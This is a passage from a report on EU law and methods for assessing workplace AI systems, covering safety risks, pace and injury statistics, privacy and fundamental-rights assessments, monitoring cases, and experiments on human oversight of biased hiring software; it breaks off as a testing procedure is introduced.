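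Software that controls the speed of a conveyor belt is a safety component if a fault could make the belt speed up and drag in someone's hand, even though the software's purpose is efficiency. It is not a safety component if the only danger is that a properly working belt runs too fast for eight hours. Annex III would not cover the software either if it set one speed for everyone based on the volume of orders and did not evaluate anyone's behaviour. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to minimise operators' fatigue and psychological stress, and to avoid letting the machine determine the pace of work. But if the employer buys the software separately from the belt, the software's provider may not have to assess strain at all.

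The European Union's Platform Work Directive is much more explicit. It requires delivery, taxi and other platforms to evaluate the risks of their automated monitoring and decision-making systems, especially accidents, psychosocial harm and ergonomic harm. Platforms must check that their safeguards suit the particular work environment, and they must not use the systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers. At least every two years, they must also evaluate how individual automated decisions affect people. The health and safety rules protect only people in an employment relationship, including those the law presumes to be employees, so they do not protect a genuinely self-employed courier on the same app. A platform that builds its own dispatch software would have to carry out this evaluation as well as the one the AI Act requires.

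Countries had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. In the rest of the EU, workers generally cannot yet enforce the new duty against a private company, because a directive must first become national law.

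### How software can harm workers, and how strong the evidence is

Surveys can measure how common the possible causes of harm are. *OSH Pulse 2025* (Belli and De Keulenaer, 2025) reports on 28,220 telephone interviews with workers in the EU, Iceland and Norway, carried out in spring 2025 for EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. According to EU-OSHA's *Use of digital technologies in the workplace*, 48% of the EU workers surveyed said that digital technology set the speed or pace of their work, 30% that it left them working in isolation, 28% that it increased their workload and 16% that it reduced their say over how they worked. The question covered all digital technology, including laptops, so the figures do not measure how often AI harms workers.

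The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked more specific questions in a survey of 70,316 people in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that software automatically allocated working time for 24% of workers. In Eurofound's *A new world of work*, only 10% said that a computer programme determined to a large or some extent when they had to work, so the wording of the question clearly affects the answers. About 7% of workers in the Joint Research Centre's survey had their location or movements tracked and also took directions from an algorithm. This group reported more stress and less autonomy, as did the 2% who were subject to every form of monitoring and algorithmic management in the survey. Another 9%, often in finance and insurance, had software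 that monitored their activity and evaluated their performance, but their conditions were not significantly worse.

These are correlations, and the 7% work mostly in industries such as mining, transport and logistics, where jobs were often stressful and tightly controlled before employers used algorithms. To measure the software's effect, a researcher has to compare similar workers with and without it, or the same workers before and after its introduction. Such studies exist for some of the ways software can harm people, but few concern AI.

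Robots can hit people, but they also take over dangerous tasks. *Industrial robots, Workers' safety, and health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American regions with different exposure to industrial robots. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year. The same increase was also associated with more deaths from drugs and alcohol in American counties, possibly because robots threatened people's jobs. Among German workers, exposure was linked to less physically demanding work and had no significant effect on mental health.

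**Work intensity.** *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40% lower in the robotic warehouses, but less severe ones were 77% higher, probably because robots save pickers from walking and hauling, while pickers at fixed stations repeat the same movements faster. Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses got robots, so other differences between the sites may explain part of the result. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that an internal Amazon study had linked speed to injuries, and that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon disputed the report and the study's methods.

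*Job Quality and Digitalisation*, a trade-union page, cites research that automated scheduling and monitoring contribute to more unpredictable hours. In 2017 Seattle began to require large retail and food employers to give two weeks' notice of shifts. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021) compared workers there with similar workers in other cities and found that schedules became more predictable and sleep improved. This is fairly good evidence that unpredictability itself does harm, whether a manager or an algorithm causes it.

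Ravid and colleagues (2022) found in a meta-analysis of 94 samples, with more than 23,000 people, that electronic performance monitoring increased stress and did not improve performance. Monitoring can also lead people to take physical risks. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. These interviews do not show how often this happens.

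**Loss of control and isolation.** Workers have job strain when they face high demands and have little control over their work. Kivimäki and colleagues (2012) pooled data on nearly 200,000 Europeans and found that those with job strain had a 23% higher risk of coronary heart disease. They adjusted for age, sex and social position, but could not rule out that other differences between the groups explained the result. There is less evidence on isolation. Software that routes pickers so that they never meet may make them lonely, and it leaves nobody nearby to help after a fall.

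### Hazard analysis and tests of the software

A provider can begin with a hazard analysis that includes harm the system could cause while working correctly. In one method, system-theoretic process analysis, the analyst takes each instruction the system can give and checks whether harm could follow if the system does not give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long. For a picking system, this might reveal that it never prompts a break during a rush, raises targets during a heatwave, or reassigns a picker who is halfway up a ladder. An analysis limited to faults would miss these hazards because they can occur without a broken component.

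A system that stops a robot arm when someone approaches needs physical tests. The basic distance is:

Stopping distance = walking speed × (detection time + stopping time)

Machinery standards assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the software takes 0.3 seconds to recognise a person and the robot arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the person covers about 1.3 metres before it stops. If recognition takes 0.8 seconds in dim light, they cover about 2.1 metres. The arm's movement adds to both distances. The tester therefore has to vary the lighting, clothing and posture, and include people who are crouching, partly hidden or using a wheelchair.

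A perfect test result only sets an upper bound on the miss rate. After 3,000 approaches without a miss, the system could still miss up to about 0.1% of people, or one every two days at 500 approaches a day. A manufacturer that cannot run far more tests should add a safeguard that does not depend on the AI, such as a light barrier.

The dangers of a work pace can take several weeks to appear, so the provider has to simulate them. Suppose the picking software sets each week's target 2% above the previous week's average, and pickers keep up because they fear for their jobs. After 20 weeks the target is 49% higher, although each increase looked small. This is the same kind of feedback loop as in the allocation of bonus orders.

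The provider can estimate the effect of this on pickers' backs with the lifting equation of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The equation starts from a maximum load of 23 kg and lowers it for awkward reaches, heights, twists and grips, and for frequent lifting. Dividing the actual load by the resulting limit gives an index, and an index above 1 means a raised risk of back pain for some workers. In the table, everyone lifts 8 kg boxes for a full shift, and the shelf layout reduces the limit to 18.4 kg before any reduction for frequency.

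| Week | Lifts per minute | Recommended limit | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 8.3 kg | 0.97 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 6.7 kg | 1.2 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 5.1 kg | 1.6 |

The boxes weigh the same throughout, but they are just within the limit at first and well over it by week 20. The provider could remove the loop and cap the target at four lifts a minute. It would still need other measurements, because the equation does not cover repeated wrist movements, heat or the fear of missing a target. Motion sensors or trained observers can measure posture and repetition while volunteers work at the software's pace in a mock warehouse.

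The provider of a shift-scheduling system can run it on a year of realistic demand, including Christmas and a wave of sick leave, and count short rests, late changes and long runs of working days. EU law generally requires 11 hours of rest between shifts. A worker who finishes at 22:00 and starts again at 09:00 gets exactly 11 hours, but a 45-minute journey each way leaves only 9.5 hours at home to eat, wash and sleep. The provider should therefore count near-minimum rests as well as illegal ones, and check how they are distributed among staff. If 2% of all rests are this short, but they all fall on the 10% of staff with the most open availability, those workers have a short rest after one in five shifts on average.

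### Why injury counts are rarely enough

The most direct test would be to introduce the software at some workplaces and count injuries. Suppose warehouses normally have 6 injuries per 100 worker-years, where a worker-year is one person working for one year, and the software would raise this to 8. The provider wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% level of significance. If injuries occur independently, the number of worker-years needed in each group is approximately:

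n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 + 0.08) / (0.08 − 0.06)² ≈ 2,750

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The provider would need to follow 2,750 workers with the software and 2,750 without it for a year. During that year, about 55 more people than usual would be injured because of the software, which is much of the harm the test was meant to prevent.

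A more realistic pilot might have 200 workers in each group for six months, or 100 worker-years per group. The provider would expect 8 injuries with the software and 6 without it, and would have only about an 8% chance of finding a significant difference. Advertising this pilot as evidence that the software is safe would mislead customers.

The problem is worse in real warehouses because workers at the same site share managers, floors and equipment, so their injuries are not independent. With 200 workers per site, even a correlation of 0.005 between the injuries of workers at the same site roughly doubles the sample size the provider needs.

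Events that happen earlier and more often than injuries are a better measure. If there are ten near misses for every injury and both rise in the same proportion, about 275 worker-years per group would be enough to detect the increase. But near misses are useful only if people report them, and pickers racing to meet a target may not stop to fill in a form. Automatic records of hard braking by forklifts or emergency stops by robots avoid this problem, but they do not capture strain.

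To measure strain, the provider can use a validated questionnaire, which researchers have tested for consistency and for its relation to other measures of health or working conditions. The Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire, for example, asks about workload, influence over work, stress and sleep, and converts the answers into scores from 0 to 100. If scores typically vary by 20 points around the average, the provider needs about 250 workers per group to detect a 5-point rise in stress. Adjusting for each worker's score before the trial could reduce this to about 160. These figures assume that workers' scores are independent of each other, so a trial at a few large sites would need more workers.

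Workers may not answer honestly if they think their supervisor will see the results, so someone other than the employer should collect the answers. The provider also has to track workers who leave. Suppose 80 of 100 pickers have a stress score of 45 and the other 20 have a score of 70, which makes the average 50. If those 20 quit because of the software, the average falls to 45 even though nobody feels any better.

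### Introducing the software in stages

A staged introduction can show whether the software caused a change. The provider draws lots to decide which workplaces start first, and measures workers' stress at all of them before and after the first group starts. Suppose the average stress score rises from 40 to 47 at the first sites, and from 41 to 44 at those still waiting. Of the 7-point rise at the first sites, 3 points probably reflect the busy season or something else that affected everyone, so the best estimate of the software's effect is 4 points.

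The number of workplaces matters as well as the number of workers. If three of six warehouses start first, there are 20 ways to draw them. Even if scores rise more at all three than at any of the others, chance alone would produce a split this clear, in either direction, in 2 of the 20 draws, or 10%. A comparison based only on the ranking of the sites could therefore never be significant at the 5% level. With four of eight warehouses, chance would produce such a split in 2 of 70 draws, or about 3%.

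Before the first sale, such a trial usually counts as testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 of the AI Act limits these tests to six months, extendable once by another six, and generally requires participants' informed consent. Pickers, like job applicants, may not feel free to refuse, so a worker representative or an outside researcher, rather than a supervisor, should ask for their consent. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the 2026 amendment also lets countries authorise real-world tests in the machinery sector, with safeguards.

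The provider should decide in advance when to stop the trial. For the picking software, it might stop if average pain scores rise by 10 points, or if the pace contributes to a single serious injury. Waiting for statistical significance would be wrong, because the workers bear the risk while the provider collects data. Some effects, such as worn joints or heart disease, take years to develop and will not appear during the trial, so the provider has to infer them from pace, posture and strain.

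### What the provider can foresee

Many harms depend on both the software and the workplace.

| Danger | What the provider controls | What the employer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Detection time, response to uncertain images | Lighting, aisle width, vehicle speed |
| Excessive pace | How the software calculates targets, upper limits | Weight of goods, staffing, penalties |
| Unpredictable shifts | Rest rules, notice periods | Opening hours, number of staff |
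| Isolation | Routes, ways to call for help | Shared breaks, supervision |
| Constant monitoring | What the software records, how often it shows scores | Whether scores affect pay or dismissal |
| Loss of control | Whether workers can reorder or refuse tasks | Whether supervisors let them |

The provider still has to consider the decisions in the last column. It cannot know how many pickers each customer will employ, but it can foresee that some customers will be understaffed and will raise the targets to compensate. If the software lets managers set targets at up to 150% of the standard pace, the provider has to test it at 150% or lower the maximum. A warning against high targets is a weak substitute, because understaffed managers are the most likely to ignore it.

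Workers can help identify settings that seem reasonable on a screen but are exhausting to work under. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains from the technology. Three firms are too few to show that this works everywhere, but a provider could easily ask pickers to try its default settings before finalising them.

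The provider should also state the conditions under which it tested the system, such as "boxes of up to 8 kg, at no more than four lifts a minute", and not just that it was "tested for safe picking". An employer whose warehouse handles 12 kg boxes could then see that the result does not apply there. At the same pace and with the same shelves, the index for those boxes would be about 1.4, and the employer would have to reduce the pace or the load before anyone started work.

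## Assessing effects on privacy, dignity and collective rights

A picking system that sets a safe pace and treats men and women alike can still record every pause. Supervisors may then learn how often someone goes to the toilet or talks to a union representative. The Article 9 assessment also covers such effects. The table gives one example for each of the EU Charter rights that workplace systems most often affect, apart from equal treatment.

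| Right (Charter article) | How a workplace system could interfere with it |
|---|---|
| Human dignity (1) | Pickers have to type in a reason for every toilet visit |
| Private life (7) | A chat monitor shows a supervisor messages about an employee's illness |
| Data protection (8) | A delivery app keeps recording a courier's location after the shift |
| Information and consultation (27) | An update switches on performance scoring before the employer has told staff representatives |
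| Collective bargaining and action (28) | Software flags teams that seem likely to strike |
| Fair working conditions (31) | A scheduler sends shift changes at night and marks down people who reply late |
| Effective remedy (47) | An app blocks a courier's account without giving a reason or a way to appeal |

The Charter binds the EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that it does not turn every private business decision into a Charter claim. The Court of Justice has let workers rely on the right to paid leave in Article 31 against private employers, but it held in 2014 that Article 27 is too general for that. Private employers therefore encounter most of these rights through the GDPR and labour law. This matters less for the provider, because Article 9 of the AI Act requires it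 to assess risks to these rights whether or not a worker could sue over them.

Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and no assessment can make a banned system lawful. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. Call-centre software that scores how irritated an employee sounds is therefore illegal, but software that guesses the employee's mood from the wording of emails is probably not covered. The drowsiness alarm for forklift drivers is not covered either, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. Gasiola and colleagues explain the medical and safety exceptions as a balancing decision, in which the interference is just as deep but the purpose justifies strict requirements instead of a ban.

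### How courts judge an interference

Lawyers ask whether an interference with a right is justified. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a limit on a right must pass five tests:

1. The law provides for it.
2. It leaves the essence of the right intact.
3. It genuinely serves a general interest that the EU recognises, or protects the rights of others.
4. It is necessary, so no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim as well.
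5. It is proportionate, so the burden on people does not outweigh the aim.

Dignity is different. The Charter calls it inviolable, so no benefit can justify violating it.

Article 52(1) applies mainly to laws and public authorities, but a private employer faces a similar test under the GDPR. If it relies on its legitimate interests to monitor staff, it must name the interest, show that it needs the data, and weigh the interest against the workers' rights.

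Multiplying probability by severity leaves out the reason for an interference and the alternatives to it. Even a mild interference fails the necessity test if the employer could manage without it, while a serious one may pass if it prevents deaths. Probability is also of little use in assessing a chat monitor that reads private messages whenever it works as designed. If the employer monitors only half the staff, the expected risk falls by half, but those still monitored are no better off. The calculation is more useful for uncertain events, such as a leak of the recorded messages.

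A provider has to apply these tests without knowing its customers' workplaces. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with broad scenarios of use, dividing them into more specific ones, and then resolving conflicts between rights in each. For software that monitors employees' screens, the provider might start with office work, then consider people who work from home, and then those who use their own computers to do so. Screenshots that are tolerable in an office could capture a family's medical letters on an employee's own computer.

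### Three decisions on monitoring

*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) is the leading European judgment on reading employees' messages. Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. It recorded his messages for just over a week, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée, and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. The Court is not an EU court, but EU Charter rights that correspond to those in the European Convention on Human Rights offer at least the same protection.

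The judges held that an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to zero. They also listed what national courts should check:

- whether the employer gave notice before the monitoring began;
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages;
- what reasons the employer had;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what consequences the employee suffered;
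- what safeguards the employee had.

Much of this depends on the employer, but a provider can make compliance easier or harder. It could design the software to notify each employee before recording starts and, by default, to record the volume of messages rather than their content.

In December 2023 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million over how it monitored work in its warehouses. Pickers and packers carried scanners that recorded each task. One indicator flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, another flagged interruptions of ten minutes or more, and a third recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes. The CNIL considered that these indicators could force employees to justify even very short pauses. It accepted that running a large warehouse requires detailed data in real time, but found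 that Amazon did not need to keep every worker's detailed figures for 31 days. It suggested that weekly aggregates would be enough for purposes such as evaluating staff.

Amazon disputed the findings and appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, so the CNIL's decision is better evidence of how a regulator reasons than of settled law. The decision is still useful to providers because the CNIL expected each indicator and each retention period to be justified separately.

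The Italian authority's case against Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, involved several rights. The authority opened an investigation after a rider died in a road accident in 2022 and the platform sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million over the data of more than 35,000 riders. It found that the app had sent riders' locations to other companies, even while running in the background. It also found that riders lacked a proper way to get a human to review automated decisions, including decisions to block them.

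The authority also found that Foodinho had monitored riders without the safeguards in Italian labour law, which generally requires an employer to reach an agreement with the unions or get a permit from the labour inspectorate. A provider that assessed only data security would have missed both this problem and the lack of human review.

### Rating the severity of an interference

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, object that many assessment methods define severity by words such as "gravity" or "intensity", which are just as vague. They start from the rules that put a right into practice, such as the GDPR, and ask how serious a breach of those rules would be. Their objective criteria are:

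- how seriously the law itself treats the breach, for example in the level of fines;
- whether the breach can be reversed;
- how long it lasts and how often it recurs;
- how many people and places it involves;
- whether it breaks several laws at once.

They consider a breach more serious when there is an imbalance of power between the parties, as with employees. They also consider how society, the affected group and individuals perceive the breach. To learn how people perceive location tracking after a shift, the provider could consult surveys, a riders' union and a few riders. They separately discuss adverse effects on people, such as financial or psychological harm.

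Malgieri and Santos give no formula for combining the criteria, and they acknowledge weaknesses in each one. For instance, counting broken rules can exaggerate the effect. A company that fails to tell people they can withdraw their consent breaches at least four provisions of the GDPR, but all four express the same duty. Perceptions can also mislead, because people may not notice an interference or may have got used to it.

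The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero has developed a method that does combine ratings. Experts who know the case law and the system rate four things for each right, usually on a scale of low, medium, high and very high:

| Component | What the experts rate |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | The probability of an adverse outcome, and how much of the group at risk it could affect |
| Severity | The gravity of the effect on the right, and the effort needed to overcome and reverse it |

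A grid then turns likelihood and severity into one rating for that right. Mantelero wants assessors to design the grid for the context and explain it, since no single grid suits every system. He opposes adding up the ratings for different rights, because strong data protection cannot make up for discrimination. Assessors weigh competing interests, such as safety, only after rating the effect on each right. The Canadian government's assessment tool for automated decisions does use a total score. On Mantelero's count, at most 20 of its 126 points for impact come from questions about effects on people's rights, so the other questions can easily outweigh them.

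The method still depends on who the experts are. Malgieri and Santos accept that assessors need expert judgement, but warn that it can make political choices look scientific. A provider can reduce this problem by recording each expert's ratings before the group discusses them and publishing the reasons for the final ratings.

### Two versions of an idle-time monitor

Suppose a warehouse has 400 pickers in teams of 20. A monitor uses their scanner data to work out when they are idle, with a trained model to tell waiting from resting. (A simple timer would probably not count as an AI system.) One version reports each picker's status to supervisors every minute, which makes 960,000 entries in a week of five eight-hour shifts. The other version reports one weekly total for each team, or 20 figures.

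Mantelero's method requires a grid. The assessors here combine two ratings by taking the midpoint and rounding up, which is cautious but not the only reasonable choice.

The minute-by-minute version is very likely to reveal personal habits, and it covers every picker, so the likelihood of harm to private life is very high. The gravity is high because a pattern of toilet visits can suggest pregnancy or illness. The effort needed to reverse the harm is also high, because a picker who loses a job over the data may have to go to court. High gravity and high effort make the severity high, which combines with the very high likelihood to give a very high risk.

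In the weekly version, one person's pauses are hard to detect. If pickers are idle for 40 minutes a day on average, a team's weekly total is 4,000 minutes, and someone who takes an extra half-hour every day adds only 150. Likelihood is therefore low, and severity is medium because the total does not show when anyone paused. Together these give a medium risk.

The table shows likelihood, then severity, then the resulting risk.

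| Right | Individuals, every minute | Team totals, every week |
|---|---|---|
| Private life | Very high, high: **very high** | Low, medium: **medium** |
| Fair working conditions | High, high: **high** | Medium, medium: **medium** |
| Collective action | Medium, high: **high** | Low, high: **medium** |
| Effective remedy | Medium, medium: **medium** | Medium, medium: **medium** |

Pickers who know that supervisors can see every pause may skip breaks. Individual data could also show who stopped to talk to a union representative. Team totals reduce the pressure to skip breaks but may lead colleagues to put pressure on slower workers. Switching to team totals also leaves the risk to an effective remedy unchanged. A picker can dispute an individual record only if the software shows it to them, and a picker whose team loses a bonus has no record of their own to dispute. Combining all these effects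 into a single score would hide this remaining risk.

These ratings do not show whether either version is justified. The provider has to define the monitor's purpose narrowly before it can judge whether the tracking is necessary. If the employer wants to find blocked aisles and stock shortages, team totals and a button for reporting obstacles would probably work as well as minute-by-minute tracking, so the tracking is unnecessary. If the employer wants to find out whether a particular picker is avoiding work, team totals are useless. But that aim hardly justifies recording 400 people all the time, since a supervisor could talk to the picker or carry out a short check based on a specific suspicion.

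The weekly version is safer only if the software deletes the individual entries soon after adding them up. If it merely hides them, the provider should expect that a manager may later ask for them. The weekly version also reveals more about individuals in small teams. In a team of two, the same extra half-hour a day would add 150 minutes to a normal total of 400, and either picker could work out the other's share. The provider could set a minimum team size and prevent customers from lowering it.

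### What providers and employers consider in practice

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, held between summer 2024 and early 2025. Seven interviews concerned employment: two with providers, two with deployers and three with experts. They covered tools for ranking applicants, assessing their skills and recommending jobs, but not employee monitoring.

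None of the providers or deployers in any field assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks. One provider of an employment system met every quarter to discuss the assumptions behind its test data, and felt that this "operated as a risk management system" even though it wasn't called one. An employer had measured bias by sex and age, which raised awareness but led to no further action.

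In employment, interviewees mainly discussed bias, and some mentioned privacy. Only one deployer touched on the right to a remedy, by mentioning a complaints procedure on its website. No provider or deployer in this field raised the freedom to choose an occupation, consultation of workers or collective bargaining. Across all fields, providers and deployers relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, and FRA often could not tell why they had chosen a measure or whether anyone had tested it.

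The study is too small to show how common these gaps are, and it took place before the official guidance and standards were ready. But people who agree to an interview about fundamental rights are probably more interested in them than most, so the average company may well do less. The agency's list of rights for employment also reflects its focus on recruitment. It includes consultation and bargaining but not dignity or fair working conditions, so a provider of monitoring software that used it as a checklist would miss two of the rights most at risk.

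FRA recommends describing the system, identifying the people it affects, and assessing and reducing the effects on each relevant right. Assessors should always consider privacy, equality and access to a remedy. They should then ask whether the interference with rights is necessary and whether its benefits justify the remaining risk, including by comparison with methods that do not use AI. This last step adds the proportionality test to the assessment. Article 9 does not expressly require that test of providers, since it requires them to reduce a system's risks but not to show that customers need the system.

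### Involving workers and their representatives

The AI Act does not require a provider to consult workers about its risk assessment, and the draft standard on risk management only recommends it. Employers must inform workers and their representatives, but this duty does not give them a right to vote or comment.

Other laws go further. A 2002 EU directive requires larger employers to consult staff representatives on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of its works council, the elected body that represents staff, before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. The AI Act leaves such rules in place, but they bind the employer and often apply only after the provider has designed the product.

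A provider has good reasons to involve workers earlier. Pickers know that a scanner can be silent because its battery is flat, a pallet is late or they are helping a new colleague. A model that classifies all these silences as rest produces false records, and developers might never notice. Workers can also judge better than an outside expert how it feels when a supervisor asks about a three-minute pause. Consulting them partly answers the objection that a provider weighs strangers' rights against its own sales.

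Consulting affected people is difficult in practice. A provider may have hundreds of customers, and the representatives at one warehouse do not speak for agency staff at another. Job applicants usually have no representatives at all. A majority may accept monitoring that most harms a few people, such as workers with a bladder condition. Following the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Malgieri and Santos note that assessors should take perceptions into account without treating them as decisive.

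A works agreement does not make unlawful monitoring lawful. In December 2024 the Court of Justice held, in a German case, that a works agreement on employees' data must still meet the GDPR's requirements, including necessity, and that courts can fully review whether it does.

On balance, providers have strong reason to consult the people affected, as long as they treat the responses as evidence and not as permission. The provider of the idle-time monitor could show sample reports to pickers, agency workers and union representatives at several customers, and ask what a supervisor could learn about workers from the reports. It would then record their objections and what it changed in response. As with the stress questionnaires, someone other than the employer should run the sessions.

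The provider also affects how well employers can consult their own staff. Marciniak warns that dependence on proprietary software can limit what employers and workers' representatives are able to inspect. A provider can supply a plain list of what the software records, who sees the data and when the software deletes it, and keep new monitoring functions off until the customer turns them on. If a works council negotiates reporting by weekly team totals, the software also needs a setting that stops managers from switching back to minute-by-minute reports.

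## Testing the system with the people who supervise it

A CV ranker can pass every test described so far and still produce unfair shortlists once recruiters use it. Recruiters may reinstate applicants the software wrongly rejected, ignore its scores, or combine them with their own preferences. A warehouse manager may relax a harsh picking target or enforce it strictly. Audits that submit matched applications only to the software cannot detect how people respond to its output, so the provider also has to test the software together with its users.

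### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged. The provider can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

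- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

An override can be too laborious to use in practice. For example, few recruiters will restore a rejected applicant on a busy day if they have to write a page of reasons. Punzi and colleagues suggest asking whether recruiters can correct parsing errors and adjust rankings in ordinary cases, whether the software logs these changes, and whether the provider uses them to improve it. They also ask whether more than one person checks each case. The Act requires a second person only for certain biometric identification systems.

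The wording on automation bias is weak, because a provider could claim that a reminder on the screen makes recruiters "aware" of it. But the article also requires oversight to be effective, and under Article 9 the provider's tests must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for mandatory tests with human overseers. The Act does not expressly require them, but it is hard to see how else a provider could show that oversight works. The provider also cannot count on well-trained users, because under the amendment providers and employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

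### Two experiments with biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant chose between two applicants twelve times (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The personnel professionals were hiring people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

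About a third of the participants had no AI advice. Another third had a "fair" system that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest had a discriminatory one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned users of the discriminatory system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how sex raised or lowered each applicant's grade.

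Without advice, participants favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the advantage for women but not the one for Germans. The discriminatory system led participants to favour men, even though they were no more likely to follow it than the fair one and often ignored both. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much closer adherence among 528 members of the American public. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. Anyone who passed the check therefore had to favour one group by two to one. The table shows how often they favoured White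 candidates for well-paid jobs.

| Simulated AI advice | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

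Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on tests of real models, and participants reproduced it almost exactly. Even participants who considered the advice poor shifted their choices a long way towards it when the system recommended only non-White candidates.

The experiments differ in ways that may explain why participants followed the advice to different degrees. Wilson's participants had little time, and because the candidates were equally good, following the advice seemed to have no downside. The European professionals compared short tables of characteristics instead of résumés, and many had years of experience. Neither experiment isolates these factors, so a provider cannot use the results to predict how closely its own customers will follow a score.

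The American experiment also shows a limit of the override button. Each recommendation was defensible because any of the four candidates would have been a reasonable choice. The bias appeared only across many decisions, so a recruiter looking at one vacancy could not see it. The software has to show overseers selection rates by group over time, where the employer can lawfully collect the data, to give them a real chance of noticing such bias.

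### Which remedies have worked

No direct replication of the American experiment appears to have been published by early December 2026. The evidence on remedies is mixed. Wilson and colleagues had some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. This seemed to make participants select candidates who did not fit the stereotype up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

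Explanations have often failed to help people resist a system's bad recommendations. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. In the European study, showing people each characteristic's effect did not stop the discriminatory system from influencing them. In follow-up interviews, participants made the sensible request for clearer guidance on when to override the system, but the study did not test whether such guidance would help.

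The most encouraging evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters see a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or skip before searching the CV database themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares the rates at which women and men in the database were contacted for 58,765 jobs over 27 months. If Jobindex had contacted only the top recommended candidates, the women's rate would have been 0.70 of the men's. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.85 when they used it. Most of the improvement came from the searches recruiters did after looking at the list, where the ratio was 0.88.

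Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the jobs in the two groups may differ. The comparison also covers everyone in the database, not just people qualified for each job. Jobindex hides names, photographs and sex from its recruiters, which may be a large part of why their review helped women. Employers that show recruiters all three may not get the same result.

Better software can also make its users less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. This pattern is known as "falling asleep at the wheel". A provider that improves its ranking software should therefore repeat the test with recruiters.

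### A test with planted errors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, begins by defining the task, its risks and the outcomes that matter. In its hiring example, a system scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100, and the risk is that it rates applicants below their actual suitability. For the CV ranker, the provider could define the task in the same way and then test it with recruiters as follows:

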